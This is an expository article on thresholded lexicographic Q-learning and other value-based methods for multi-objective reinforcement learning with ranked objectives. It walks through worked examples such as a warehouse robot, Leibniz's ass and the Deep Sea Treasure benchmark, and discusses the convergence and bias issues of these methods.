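# Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning and other value-based methods for ranked objectives

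## Ranked objectives in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward. Most of the theory assumes a single reward signal, but many tasks have several objectives, and often a designer can rank them without being able to say how much of one is worth giving up for another. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, where some objectives matter categorically more than others. They point out that there is generally no straightforward way to combine such objectives into one reward without sometimes giving the agent a reason to put a lesser objective first.

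Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) is one response to this problem. The agent keeps a separate estimate of long-run reward for each objective. To choose an action, it goes through the objectives in order of importance and discards the actions that are not good enough on each. In some versions, an action is good enough if its estimate reaches a fixed threshold. In others, its estimate must be within a set distance of the best available action's. The first algorithm of this kind, from 1998, modifies Q-learning, a standard method for a single reward signal.

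### One reward signal

The standard model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and action.

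A policy, π, is a rule that gives the agent's action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s first and follows the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-function, the one that belongs to the best possible policy, satisfies an equation named after Richard Bellman:

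Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here E stands for the average over random outcomes and b runs over the actions available in the next state. An agent that knows this function needs nothing else, since in each state it can take the action with the highest Q. Q-learning estimates the function from experience, without a model of the transition probabilities. After each step the agent moves one table entry a little towards what it has just observed:

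Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward the target. Suppose the current entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the entry rises from 4 to 4.15.

The agent's guesses settle down even though it corrects them with other guesses, because the problem has two features. First, rewards add up. The return from now on is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the agent can build a long-run total from single steps. Second, the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there, so one entry per state and action is enough. An agent that arrives at a junction with 3 points faces the same decision as one that arrives with 30, because past earnings add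 the same amount to every option.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives the rest of the argument in full. Applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to two different tables of Q-values produces two new tables, and subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards. The two maxima differ by at most the largest gap between matching entries in the original tables, and γ multiplies that difference. The largest gap therefore shrinks by at least the factor γ with each application. With γ = 0.9, it falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. Repeated application makes every starting table converge to the optimal Q-function.

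Q-learning carries out this procedure with random samples, one entry at a time, so it needs further conditions. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rates for each entry have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. The rates must stay large enough to correct poor initial estimates and become small enough to average out the noise. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, has since verified a version of the theorem in the proof checker Lean, for an agent that explores with a fixed policy. Both results apply when a lookup table stores the values. Watkins had already found that the method may fail to converge correctly with other representations, such as a neural network.

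### Several reward signals

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from a standard one only in its reward, which is a vector with one number per objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir whose operator wants to produce electricity, supply farmers and avoid floods. Returns and values are vectors too, so a policy π has a value V₁ for the first objective, V₂ for the second, and so on.

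With a single objective, any two policies have values that one can compare. With vectors this often fails, since one policy may produce more electricity and the other fewer floods. Some comparisons remain uncontroversial. Policy π Pareto-dominates policy π′ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for some i

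A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto-optimal policies together form the Pareto front. The front can be very large, even infinite, and dominance does not rank the policies on it, so someone has to supply a preference to choose between them.

### Three ways to rank value vectors

The most common choice is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …, with positive weights that add up to 1. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that its great advantage is that rewards stay additive, so standard algorithms work unchanged. But the weights are exchange rates between objectives, and they are hard to state when the objectives are money, time and carbon emissions. In practice, according to Hayes and colleagues, engineers guess some weights, look at the resulting behaviour and guess again. Some Pareto-optimal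 policies also cannot be found with any choice of weights.

Strict lexicographic order ranks lists of values the way a dictionary orders words, using the second values only if the first are equal. Skalse and colleagues define the optimal policies by keeping, of all policies, those with the highest expected return on objective 1, then, of these, those with the highest expected return on objective 2, and so on down the list.

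Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) adds a threshold τᵢ for every objective except the last. Gains above the threshold count for nothing. In the formulation of Tercan and Prabhu, a vector u ranks above a vector v, with K objectives, if there is some objective i such that

- uⱼ ≥ min(vⱼ, τⱼ) for every more important objective j, and
- min(uᵢ, τᵢ) > min(vᵢ, τᵢ) if i < K, or u_K > v_K if i = K.

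This amounts to capping every entry except the last at its threshold and then comparing the capped vectors in dictionary order. The last objective has no cap; *gTLO* (2022), which presents a neural-network version, formally sets this objective's threshold to plus infinity.

A small example shows how the three rankings differ. A delivery robot can cross a warehouse by a detour, a side aisle or the main aisle. Objective 1 is a safety score and objective 2 is a speed score, and higher is better for both. The safety threshold is 7.

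| Action | Safety | Speed | Weighted sum (½, ½) | Safety capped at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Side aisle | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Main aisle | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

No action dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. The weighted sum ranks the main aisle first because its large gain in speed outweighs the loss of safety. Strict lexicographic order selects the detour for its safety score of 10. TLO eliminates the main aisle on the first objective, where the detour and the side aisle tie at 7, and then selects the side aisle because it is faster.

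The speed score did not affect the strict ranking. Even if the side aisle scored 9.99 for safety and a million for speed, the detour would still win. Speed would matter only if the side aisle's safety score were exactly 10. Exact ties can occur, for instance when safety means "no collision" and several routes are certain to avoid collisions. When the first objective varies continuously, such ties are rare, so the lower objectives rarely affect the choice.

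A threshold deliberately creates ties between actions. The agent only has to keep safety at 7 or above, rather than make it as high as possible, and it then chooses the fastest of the actions that meet this requirement. Decision theorists call this satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Li and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* that capping values at the threshold makes all actions above it equally "good enough" for that objective.

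A weighted sum can also put the side aisle first, but only if the weight on safety is between about 0.64 and 0.67. Any threshold above 4 and up to 8 has the same effect. The example's numbers favour thresholds, and others would give a wider band of weights. Still, a designer can pick a safety threshold by thinking about safety alone, whereas a suitable weight also depends on the speed scores.

If no action reaches the threshold, the cap changes nothing and TLO picks the safest action. With a threshold of 12, for example, the robot takes the detour. If every action reaches the threshold, safety doesn't affect the decision. TLO can also be indifferent between two actions when one dominates the other. A fourth route with safety 9 and speed 5 would be safer than the side aisle and just as fast, but the two tie under a threshold of 7, so an agent that breaks ties at random will take the worse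 one half the time.

In this example the robot makes a single choice, so ranking actions is equivalent to ranking policies. In longer tasks the two rankings can differ. A capped total is not a sum of separate rewards, so the Bellman equation that justifies Q-learning no longer applies.

### Thresholds on averages and thresholds on episodes

The robot's routes had fixed scores. When outcomes are random, a threshold on "the return" is ambiguous, because one can average first or apply the threshold first. Write **G** for the vector of returns in one episode (one complete run of the task) and u for a utility function, a rule that turns a vector into a score. The two criteria are

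- scalarised expected return (SER): choose π to maximise u(E[**G**]);
- expected scalarised return (ESR): choose π to maximise E[u(**G**)].

The two agree if u is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, but they may differ if u applies a threshold. Suppose the robot has two policies. The erratic policy has a safety return of 12 in half of its episodes and 4 in the other half, with a speed return of 6. The steady policy always has a safety return of 8 and a speed return of 5. The safety threshold is still 7.

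Under SER, both policies average 8 on safety and meet the threshold, so the erratic policy wins because it is faster, even though it falls short of the threshold in every second episode. Under ESR, the cap applies to each episode. The erratic policy then scores 7 in its good episodes and 4 in its bad ones, an average of 5.5, and loses to the steady policy, which scores 7 every time. Capping each episode and then averaging can never give a higher score than capping the average.

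ESR combined with a cap is strict, because the average of the capped returns equals 7 only if practically every episode reaches 7. A policy that misses once in a thousand episodes averages just below 7. If all available policies miss occasionally, there may be no ties left, and the speed objective again has no effect. A utility function with a penalty is less strict. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) uses one that returns the value of the second objective if the first meets its threshold, and subtracts 100 from that value otherwise. Under ESR with this function, the erratic policy is worth 6 − 50 = −44 per episode, while one miss in a thousand lowers the average by only 0.1. However, the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, which is a kind of weight.

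The right criterion depends on who bears the outcome. A patient who goes through a treatment once cares about that one result, which calls for ESR. Ding and colleagues recommend SER for a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling over the year and can accept a rare bad day. Safety thresholds seem to call for ESR in most cases, since an unusually safe day does not undo an accident on another day.

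Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe a third criterion, which applies the utility function to the reward at every step, and argue that all three criteria can matter in the same problem. Their example is a work schedule with toxic substances, where harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a 30-day month. A worker who takes in 20 every day stays below the daily level but reaches 600 by the end of the month, well above the monthly level.

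### Threshold, slack and tolerance

Papers define "good enough" in three ways and use the letter τ for all of them. A threshold, written here as τ, is a fixed value of the objective. A slack is a distance below the best achievable value, written here as δ when it applies to a whole policy and η when it applies to a single choice of action. A tolerance is a slack on a single choice of action that is so small it only allows for estimation errors. In Tercan and Prabhu's example of a journey, "I need to get there in 30 minutes" sets a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" sets a slack.

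| Term | An action passes objective i if | Where τ has this meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ τᵢ | Tercan and Prabhu |
| Slack | Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ best remaining Qᵢ − ηᵢ | Li and Czarnecki, in their own algorithm |
| Tolerance | the same, with ηᵢ close to zero | Skalse and colleagues |

Li and Czarnecki's notation is the easiest to misread because they use τ for a threshold when describing the 1998 method and for a slack in their own method. They also add the slack to the best value instead of subtracting it, so the slack is negative.

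In the warehouse, a threshold of 7 and a slack of 2 happen to allow the same two routes, the detour and the side aisle. Adding 10 to all three safety scores makes them 20, 18 and 14. Every route then passes the threshold and the robot takes the main aisle, which a slack of 2 still excludes. If the scores are instead 6, 5 and 0, no route reaches 7, so the robot takes the detour under the threshold rule. The slack rule still allows the side aisle, which has a safety score of 5. With a tolerance of 0.01, the robot takes the detour in all three cases.

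## The 1998 algorithm: values capped at a threshold

Engineers ranked their criteria long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In *An engineering approach*, Waltz (1967) considered control problems in which a designer can rank performance measures by importance. The method applies the measures one after another, and the results of each stage determine the constraints for the next. Li and Czarnecki trace thresholded lexicographic ordering to this two-page paper.

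A second line of work grew out of dynamic programming, which solves a problem of several stages by finding the best decision for the last stage and working backwards. The standard version needs a numerical value for each outcome. *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (Mitten, 1974) replaced these numbers with preference relations and gave conditions under which the backward procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (Sobel, 1975) extended this from a finite number of stages to an infinite number, and showed that an optimal policy exists if and only if there is an optimal stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step.

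In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári extended ranked objectives to agents that learn from experience. They cite Sobel and an earlier article by Mitten, but not Waltz.

### Leibniz's ass

Gábor and colleagues use the running example of a hungry ass halfway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. The ass can't bear to lose any food, so it never moves and eventually starves. They propose a compromise in which the ass loses as few plates per unit of time as possible, provided that it eats enough to stay alive.

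This decision problem has 12 states, because the ass is at the left plate, at the right plate or in the middle, and each plate is full or empty. In each state the ass can stay, move left or move right. Staying at a full plate empties it and earns 1 unit of food. While the ass waits at an empty plate, new food may appear there, but the other plate may also change. No food disappears while the ass guards the plates from the middle.

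Objective 1 is food and objective 2 is the number of stolen plates, with a reward of −1 for each theft. (The original uses positive counts of thefts and reverses the order for that objective, which is equivalent.) With discounting, dividing the minimum amount of food per step by 1 − γ gives the minimum discounted total. If the ass needs 0.3 units per step and γ is 0.95, the threshold τ is 0.3 / 0.05 = 6.

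The algorithm then caps the expected food return at τ and compares policies lexicographically, so all policies with an expected food return of at least τ tie on objective 1.

### The update rules

The quantity to compute is min(τ, E[G₁]), the capped expected return. Learning it step by step requires a recursion, and Gábor and colleagues use one that caps the value at every step:

Q₁(s, a) = min( τ, r₁(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q₁(s′, b) )

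The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Their version has another cap around the sum, but this has no effect here because an average of capped values can't exceed τ.

For objective 2, the agent first needs the set of actions that are best for objective 1:

A₁(s) = { a : Q₁(s, a) = max_b Q₁(s, b) }

It then backs up the second value over this set alone:

Q₂(s, a) = r₂(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over b in A₁(s′) of Q₂(s′, b)

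With more objectives, the procedure continues in the same way. A₂ contains the actions in A₁ with the highest Q₂, and the agent considers only those actions for objective 3.

These equations assume that the transition probabilities are known. The paper also gives Q-learning rules for lexicographic rewards without a cap. Objective 1 keeps the ordinary Q-learning update, and the update for objective 2 is

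Q₂(s, a) ← Q₂(s, a) + α [ r₂ + γ max over b in A₁(s′) of Q₂(s′, b) − Q₂(s, a) ]

The capped version replaces the target for objective 1 with min(τ, r₁ + γ max_b Q₁(s′, b)), so the table for objective 1 holds capped values. *gTLO* points out that this distinguishes the original method from later ones that store ordinary Q-values and apply the threshold only when they choose an action.

The update for objective 2 must maximise only over the actions in A₁(s′). Gábor and colleagues warn that the obvious generalisation, running Q-learning on each objective separately, would be wrong because it would maximise Q₂ over all actions. Suppose the next state offers two actions, with values (10, 2) and (4, 9) for the two objectives. The agent will take the first because 10 beats 4, so arriving in this state is worth 2 on objective 2. The separate update would record 9, the value of an action the agent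 will never take. If another route ties on objective 1 and leads to a state worth 6 on objective 2, the agent should take that route. With the faulty update, it would instead choose the route valued at 9 and receive only 2 on objective 2.

### A lower bound on the true value

The recursion does not compute the capped expected return exactly. To see where the two part, split the return into the reward now, x, and the expected return from later steps, y. If x is not negative, then

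min(τ, x + y) = min(τ, x + min(τ, y))

since a future that reaches τ by itself is enough whatever happens now. So capping the expected future does no harm. But the recursion caps the value of each next state and averages afterwards, and this can give a lower number.

Suppose the threshold is 10, there is no discounting, and an action earns nothing now but leads with equal probability to a state worth 20 or a state worth 0. The action's true value is 10, which meets the threshold. After capping, the two states are worth 10 and 0, so their average is 5 and the action appears to fail. An alternative with a certain return of 6 would beat it on objective 1, even though 6 is below the threshold.

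Discounting lowers the values even when nothing is random. If the next state is worth 20 and γ is 0.9, an action that leads there without immediate reward has a true value of 18. With a threshold of 10, the capped backup gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. When the ass is in the middle, where it can't eat, the capped value is therefore at most γτ, however much it eats later. Actions can still tie there, because all those that lead to states with the full capped value receive γτ.

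Gábor and colleagues show that the capped value of a policy is never higher than its true capped return, so if the capped value reaches τ, the policy meets the threshold. A policy can also meet the threshold without its capped value reaching τ, and they concede that the approximation may lose the optimal solutions of the original problem. In a note in their 2004 revision, they thank Peter Geibel for finding a problem in the original version's step that turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with several criteria.

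Capping values during the backups can be safer than computing the exact optimal values for objective 1 and capping them afterwards. Li and Czarnecki warn that policies chosen from values capped afterwards can be arbitrarily bad, and a version of the ass example shows how. Suppose that eating now gives a return of 10, the threshold is 9 and γ is 0.95. If the ass waits for one step, it will face the same choice again, so its best return after waiting is 9.5. Both values are above 9, so the two actions tie. Waiting loses no plates, so the ass waits at every step and starves. With capped backups, waiting is worth only 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, which is below the threshold, so the ass eats.

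Learning from samples causes another underestimate, which Li and Czarnecki also identify. The equation with known probabilities averages over next states before it applies the outer cap, while the sampled update caps each observed outcome. Suppose an action earns 5 now and leads with equal chance to capped values of 10 and 0, again with a threshold of 10 and no discounting. The equation gives 5 + 5 = 10. The samples give 10 (15 before the cap) and 5, which average 7.5. Noise in a neural network's estimates adds a further bias.

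Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, restates the recursion and stresses that it suits objectives with non-negative rewards, such as food. With costs, the cap hides how far the total is below the limit. If the limit is 5 and the rest of a journey costs 2, the cap raises that 2 to 5, so one more unit of cost appears to exceed the limit even though the true total is 3. Adding a constant to every reward can make them all non-negative, but it isn't obvious how to adjust the threshold to match, and Geibel finds the new threshold by trial and error.

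Even with suitable rewards, Geibel expects the method to find policies that meet the constraint but are not the best ones that do. One reason is that the method requires the threshold to be met in every state, while the original constraint may apply only to the average over starting states. Geibel suggests setting the cap higher than the required level. In the example with 20 and 0, a cap of 20 restores the correct value of 10. On 20 randomly generated problems, the method gave less stable results than a weighted sum, and worse combinations of return and constraint violations. All 20 problems involved costs, which the method was not designed for.

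### Convergence, one objective at a time

The convergence proof for a single reward uses a contraction argument, which relies on each backup shrinking the largest gap between two tables of values. Taking a lexicographic maximum can widen that gap. If one action has values (10, 0) and another has (9.99, 50), the maximum is (10, 0). Raising the 9.99 to 10.01 changes the maximum to (10.01, 50). A change of 0.02 in one entry therefore changes the second value of the maximum by 50, and an even smaller change would do the same if the two first values were closer together. Gábor and colleagues note that no norm (way of measuring distance between vectors) avoids this, so they cannot use the contraction argument directly.

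Their main theorem covers general orderings of vector returns, for problems with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that

- the returns form a complete normed space (a Banach space), and every bounded set of returns has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in the ordering;
- if a rising sequence of returns converges, its limit is at least as high as its first member;
- the one-step backup, which turns values of next states into values of actions, is continuous and a contraction;
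- the backup is monotone, so that better values for the next states never give worse values for the actions;
- repeated backups, each followed by taking the best action, converge from any bounded starting values to one and the same fixed point.

Under these assumptions, the fixed point is the optimal value function, and an agent behaves optimally if it takes the best action according to that function in every state.

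A contraction argument would normally be used for the last assumption, but the paper instead handles the objectives in turn. The values for objective 1 depend only on earlier values for objective 1, so they follow an ordinary single-reward recursion and converge. The paper argues that the set A₁(s) must then eventually stop changing, because the number of actions is finite. From then on, objective 2 is also an ordinary single-reward problem, with fewer actions in some states, so its values converge too. The same argument then applies to objective 3 and so on. The paper suggests that similar reasoning should give convergence for Q-learning in general, but does not include a full proof.

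A finite number of actions is not enough to justify the step in which A₁ stops changing. It guarantees only that the clearly worse actions drop out. Suppose one action leads to a state y and another to a state z, and neither state ever yields any food. The true values for objective 1 are both 0, so the actions tie and objective 2 should decide. But if the initial guesses are 1 for y and 2 for z, then after n rounds they are γⁿ and 2γⁿ. Both shrink towards 0, but the guess for z is always larger, so A₁ never contains the action that leads to y, even if that action is far better for objective 2.

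When the transition probabilities are known, a cap removes some of these cases, because two actions that are both well above τ receive exactly the value τ after finitely many rounds. In Q-learning, entries usually approach τ without reaching it. Skalse and colleagues, who later proved convergence for a family of lexicographic algorithms, use a tolerance that treats such near-ties as ties.

Capping also violates monotonicity, which the theorem of Gábor and colleagues assumes. They conclude from the argument by components that the theorem covers the ass's problem, but that argument concerns only the last assumption. Suppose the threshold is 10, γ is 0.9, and an action earns 5 units of food before leading to a state with two options. The modest option has a food value of 6 and loses no plates, while the greedy option has a food value of 10 and loses 20 plates. Seen from the earlier state, both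 provide enough food, since 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4 and 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so the modest option is better. Once the agent arrives, it compares 6 with 10 and takes the greedy option. Raising the next state's value in lexicographic order, from (6, 0) to (10, −20), has therefore made the earlier action worse.

Without the cap this can't happen, because the greedy option's extra food would still count in the earlier state. The theorem's conclusion that the fixed point is optimal is therefore better supported for plain lexicographic order than for the capped version. Tercan and Prabhu likewise conclude that methods of this type lack the guarantees of Q-learning.

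### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Gábor and colleagues tested the ranking on tic-tac-toe. Objective 1 gave +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Objective 2 was to minimize the number of steps. Both used the minimax criterion, which judges a move by the opponent's strongest reply.

The 1998 algorithm uses adaptive real-time dynamic programming (ARTDP), which builds a model of the task from experience and computes values from the model, instead of Q-learning. Q-learning's counterpart for worst-case problems, Q-hat, starts with estimates that are too high and only ever lowers them. That works for one objective. With two, the set A₁ may contain the wrong actions while the estimates for objective 1 are still poor. An estimate for objective 2 can then fall below its true value, and Q-hat cannot raise it again.

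The learner always moved first and took the action that looked best. Its opponents mixed perfect and random moves at five levels of randomness, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (fully random). After training, a search covered the whole game tree that the learner's policy could reach.

| Opponent's randomness | ARTDP, objective 1 only | ARTDP, both objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 1 |
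| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1 |

The text defines these scores as the share of final positions in which the learner had not lost, but the table's caption defines them as the share of optimal moves learnt. Under either definition, the learner with two objectives scored higher against every opponent. Its games against the four imperfect opponents were also shorter, averaging about 3.3 steps, compared with about 4.2 for the learner with one objective.

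Finishing quickly ranks below winning, yet adding it as an objective helped the learner avoid losing. The paper attributes this to exploration. All step counts started at zero, so an untried move looked as if it would end the game at once. Among moves that tied on objective 1, the learner therefore preferred untried ones and saw more of the game tree. The paper tested this explanation by giving the learner with one objective two standard exploration methods, both of which sometimes pick actions that don't look best. Its results became comparable to those of the learner with two objectives.

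Since ordinary exploration achieved much the same in that check, the scores are weak evidence for ranked objectives as such. Exploration also had a drawback, because the learner with two objectives improved slightly more slowly at first, although it reached a better policy later. The researchers wanted more experiments to confirm this pattern. The experiment also did not test the capped update, because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so many moves tie exactly on objective 1 without any threshold.

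## Filtering actions by threshold, and what weighted sums miss

Unlike the 1998 algorithm, the version of TLQ that later became common keeps ordinary returns in its tables and applies the thresholds only when the agent picks an action. *gTLO* credits this version to work published in 2011 by Vamplew, Dazeley, Issabekov and others. *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008) had already argued that weighted sums are fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies. Thresholds can reach policies that no choice of weights will select.

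### The selection rule

Suppose there are K objectives, with one table Qᵢ for each and a threshold τᵢ for each except the last. In state s, the agent chooses as follows:

```
candidates ← all actions available in s
for i = 1 to K − 1:
    passing ← the candidates a with Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ τᵢ
    if passing is empty:
        return the candidate with the highest Qᵢ(s, a)
    candidates ← passing
return the candidate with the highest Q_K(s, a)
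```

If no candidate reaches the threshold for objective i, the agent picks the one with the highest Qᵢ and ignores lower-ranked objectives. For example, if two actions have passed objective 1 and have values of 4 and 3.9 for objective 2, whose threshold is 5, the agent takes the first, however much better the second is on objective 3. If two candidates tie exactly for the highest Qᵢ, the full definition of TLO compares them on the next objective. *gTLO* leaves this case out because a neural network rarely produces exact ties. During training, the agent occasionally picks a random action so that it keeps trying all of them.

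The rule compares actions without giving them a score. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues note in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a lexicographic preference may be impossible to express as a function that turns each vector into one number, so the agent needs an ordering instead.

Moving the threshold out of the update removes the underestimates caused by the cap, because the agent averages full returns before comparing the result with the threshold.

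### Deep Sea Treasure

The standard test for these methods is a grid world called Deep Sea Treasure. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid with 11 rows and 10 columns and can move one cell up, down, left or right. Each column holds one treasure, and the treasures get more valuable towards the right. An episode ends when the submarine lands on a treasure. Objective 1 is the value of that treasure, and objective 2 is time, with a reward of −1 per step.

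Ten outcomes are Pareto-optimal, one for each treasure. The first two columns below give their values as *gTLO* lists them. The third column gives the height of a straight line from the first outcome to the last, measured at that number of steps.

| Treasure | Steps | Height of the line | Thresholds that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | up to 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.7 | above 1, up to 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 28.3 | above 2, up to 3 |
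| 5 | 7 | 42.0 | above 3, up to 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 | above 5, up to 8 |
| 16 | 9 | 55.7 | above 8, up to 16 |
| 24 | 13 | 83.0 | above 16, up to 24 |
| 50 | 14 | 89.8 | above 24, up to 50 |
| 74 | 17 | 110.3 | above 50, up to 74 |
| 124 | 19 | 124 | above 74 |

A weighted sum of the two objectives amounts to the score

treasure − c × steps

where c is the amount of treasure that one extra step has to earn. On a graph with steps along the bottom and treasure up the side, all points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope c. To maximise the score, slide this line upwards until it touches the last of the ten points. With a slope of 2 the last point is the treasure of 124, and with a slope of 10 it is the treasure of 1. The other eight points all lie below the line that joins these two, so a rising line always leaves them behind before it leaves both ends. A front that sags inwards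 like this is called concave.

The treasure of 50 beats the treasure of 1 only if 50 − 14c > 1 − c, which means c < 3.77. It beats the treasure of 124 only if 50 − 14c > 124 − 19c, which means c > 14.8. No value of c satisfies both. As c rises past 6.83, the submarine switches from the richest treasure to the poorest, without ever choosing one in between.

A threshold instead discards every point on the graph below a horizontal line and selects the fastest of the rest. With a threshold of 37, the treasures of 50, 74 and 124 remain, and the submarine takes the 50 because it is the closest, at 14 steps away.

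The same reasoning works for any front. If we set each threshold to a Pareto-optimal policy's own value on that objective, the policy passes every threshold. Any other policy that passes them all is at least as good on every objective except the last. It can't also be better on the last, because it would then dominate the first policy, which is Pareto-optimal. TLO therefore ranks nothing above the first policy.

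This argument is about whole policies, so an agent that filters single actions may still fail to find the policy it needs. The limit on weighted sums applies only to deterministic policies. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between the two extreme treasures averages 62.5 units in 10 steps, which is more treasure in fewer steps than 50 in 14, although no single episode yields 62.5.

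### Which future the second table should describe

With a threshold of 37 and no discounting, the filter rejects moving down from the start, because that ends the episode with a treasure of 1. Every other move passes, because the larger treasures remain within reach. This includes moves into the edge of the grid, which leave the submarine where it is, so the threshold alone would never make the submarine go anywhere. Tercan and Prabhu believe that TLQ works on this benchmark because the second objective penalizes every step, which pushes the agent to finish.

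That push depends on how the agent learns the time values. According to *gTLO*, the 2011 algorithm updates each objective separately using that objective's own maximum, a shortcut that Gábor and colleagues had warned against. *gTLO* adds that learning with tables seemed to work despite the resulting bias. On Deep Sea Treasure, though, fully converged estimates from this update would trap the submarine. The nearest treasure is one step from the starting cell, so bumping into the edge and then diving appears to take 2 steps, while moving right appears to take 3. The submarine can't dive because the treasure of 1 fails the filter, so it bumps into the edge repeatedly. Either the successful runs stopped well short of convergence or the agents used another update.

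Later papers fix this in two ways. In the general algorithm of Vamplew and colleagues, the agent finds the action the ordering would choose in the next state, then updates all its tables towards that action's values. Li and Czarnecki's method and *gTLO* instead take a separate maximum for each objective, but only over actions that pass the filters for the more important objectives. Both give the right answer here, because bumping into the edge now counts as 15 steps and moving right as 14.

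The restricted maximum and the chosen action's values lead to different behaviour on the problem of the starving ass, where eating is worth 10, waiting one step and then eating is worth 9.5, and the threshold is 9. With the restricted maximum, waiting keeps its value of 9.5 and the ass waits forever. With the chosen action's values, the value of waiting falls while the ass waits. Once it drops below 9, the ass eats, which raises the value of waiting back towards 9.5, and the cycle starts again.

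### Experiments on fronts of known shape

The 2011 experiments compared TLQ with weighted sums on benchmarks with known Pareto fronts. According to Tercan and Prabhu's summary, TLQ did significantly better when the whole front was concave or when most of the solutions lay in its concave parts. Weighted sums did better on problems with intermediate rewards.

Issabekov and Vamplew (2012), in *An Empirical Comparison of Two Common Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, likewise ran the two most widely used algorithms on problems with known characteristics to find out which features of a problem affect each algorithm. Later papers cite their work for a condition on TLQ. *gTLO* states it as a requirement that a thresholded objective give reward only on the last step of an episode. Deep Sea Treasure meets this condition because only the treasure has a threshold.

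These studies compare sets of policies by their hypervolume. For Deep Sea Treasure, this is the area of the graph covered by outcomes that at least one learned policy equals or beats, measured from a reference point of no treasure after 25 steps. All ten policies together cover 1,155, and the two extreme policies alone cover 762. *gTLO* reports that a neural network trained on weighted sums reached 762 in all ten runs.

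The same paper collects results for tabular methods. TLQ found the complete front in about 75,000 steps, but its thresholds relied on knowledge of the front. MPQ-learning, which stores sets of undominated value vectors and has no thresholds, needed 1,250,000 steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because TLQ's leaves out the effort of learning where the treasures are.

Besides thresholds, another alternative to a weighted sum is the Chebyshev function, which scores a vector by its largest weighted distance from an ideal point. It can in principle pick out every Pareto-optimal solution, but Q-learning won't necessarily find them all. In practice, Q-learning with this function reached a hypervolume of only 938 on Deep Sea Treasure. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, still write that it is often hard to approximate the Pareto front accurately with functions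 that reduce a vector to one score.

### Where the thresholds come from

The simplest way to set a threshold is from knowledge of the task, such as a legal limit or a delivery time. This requires only one training run, but the designer needs to know roughly what is achievable. If the threshold is too high to reach, the selection rule uses its fallback and the lower objectives have little effect, while if it is too low, the submarine returns with a treasure of 1.

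When nobody knows the right threshold in advance, one can train a separate agent for each of several thresholds and choose among the results. In the Deep Sea Treasure experiments in *gTLO*, the separately trained agents used ten thresholds halfway between neighbouring treasures, from 0.5 and 1.5 up to 62 and 99. The halfway points also avoid the question of whether a value equal to the threshold passes, on which papers differ. But choosing thresholds this way requires knowing the treasures' values. Ten evenly spaced thresholds between 0.5 and 100 would find only six of the treasures, because the small ones lie so close together. The number of runs also multiplies with more objectives. Four objectives have three thresholds, so trying every combination of ten settings for each takes 1,000 runs.

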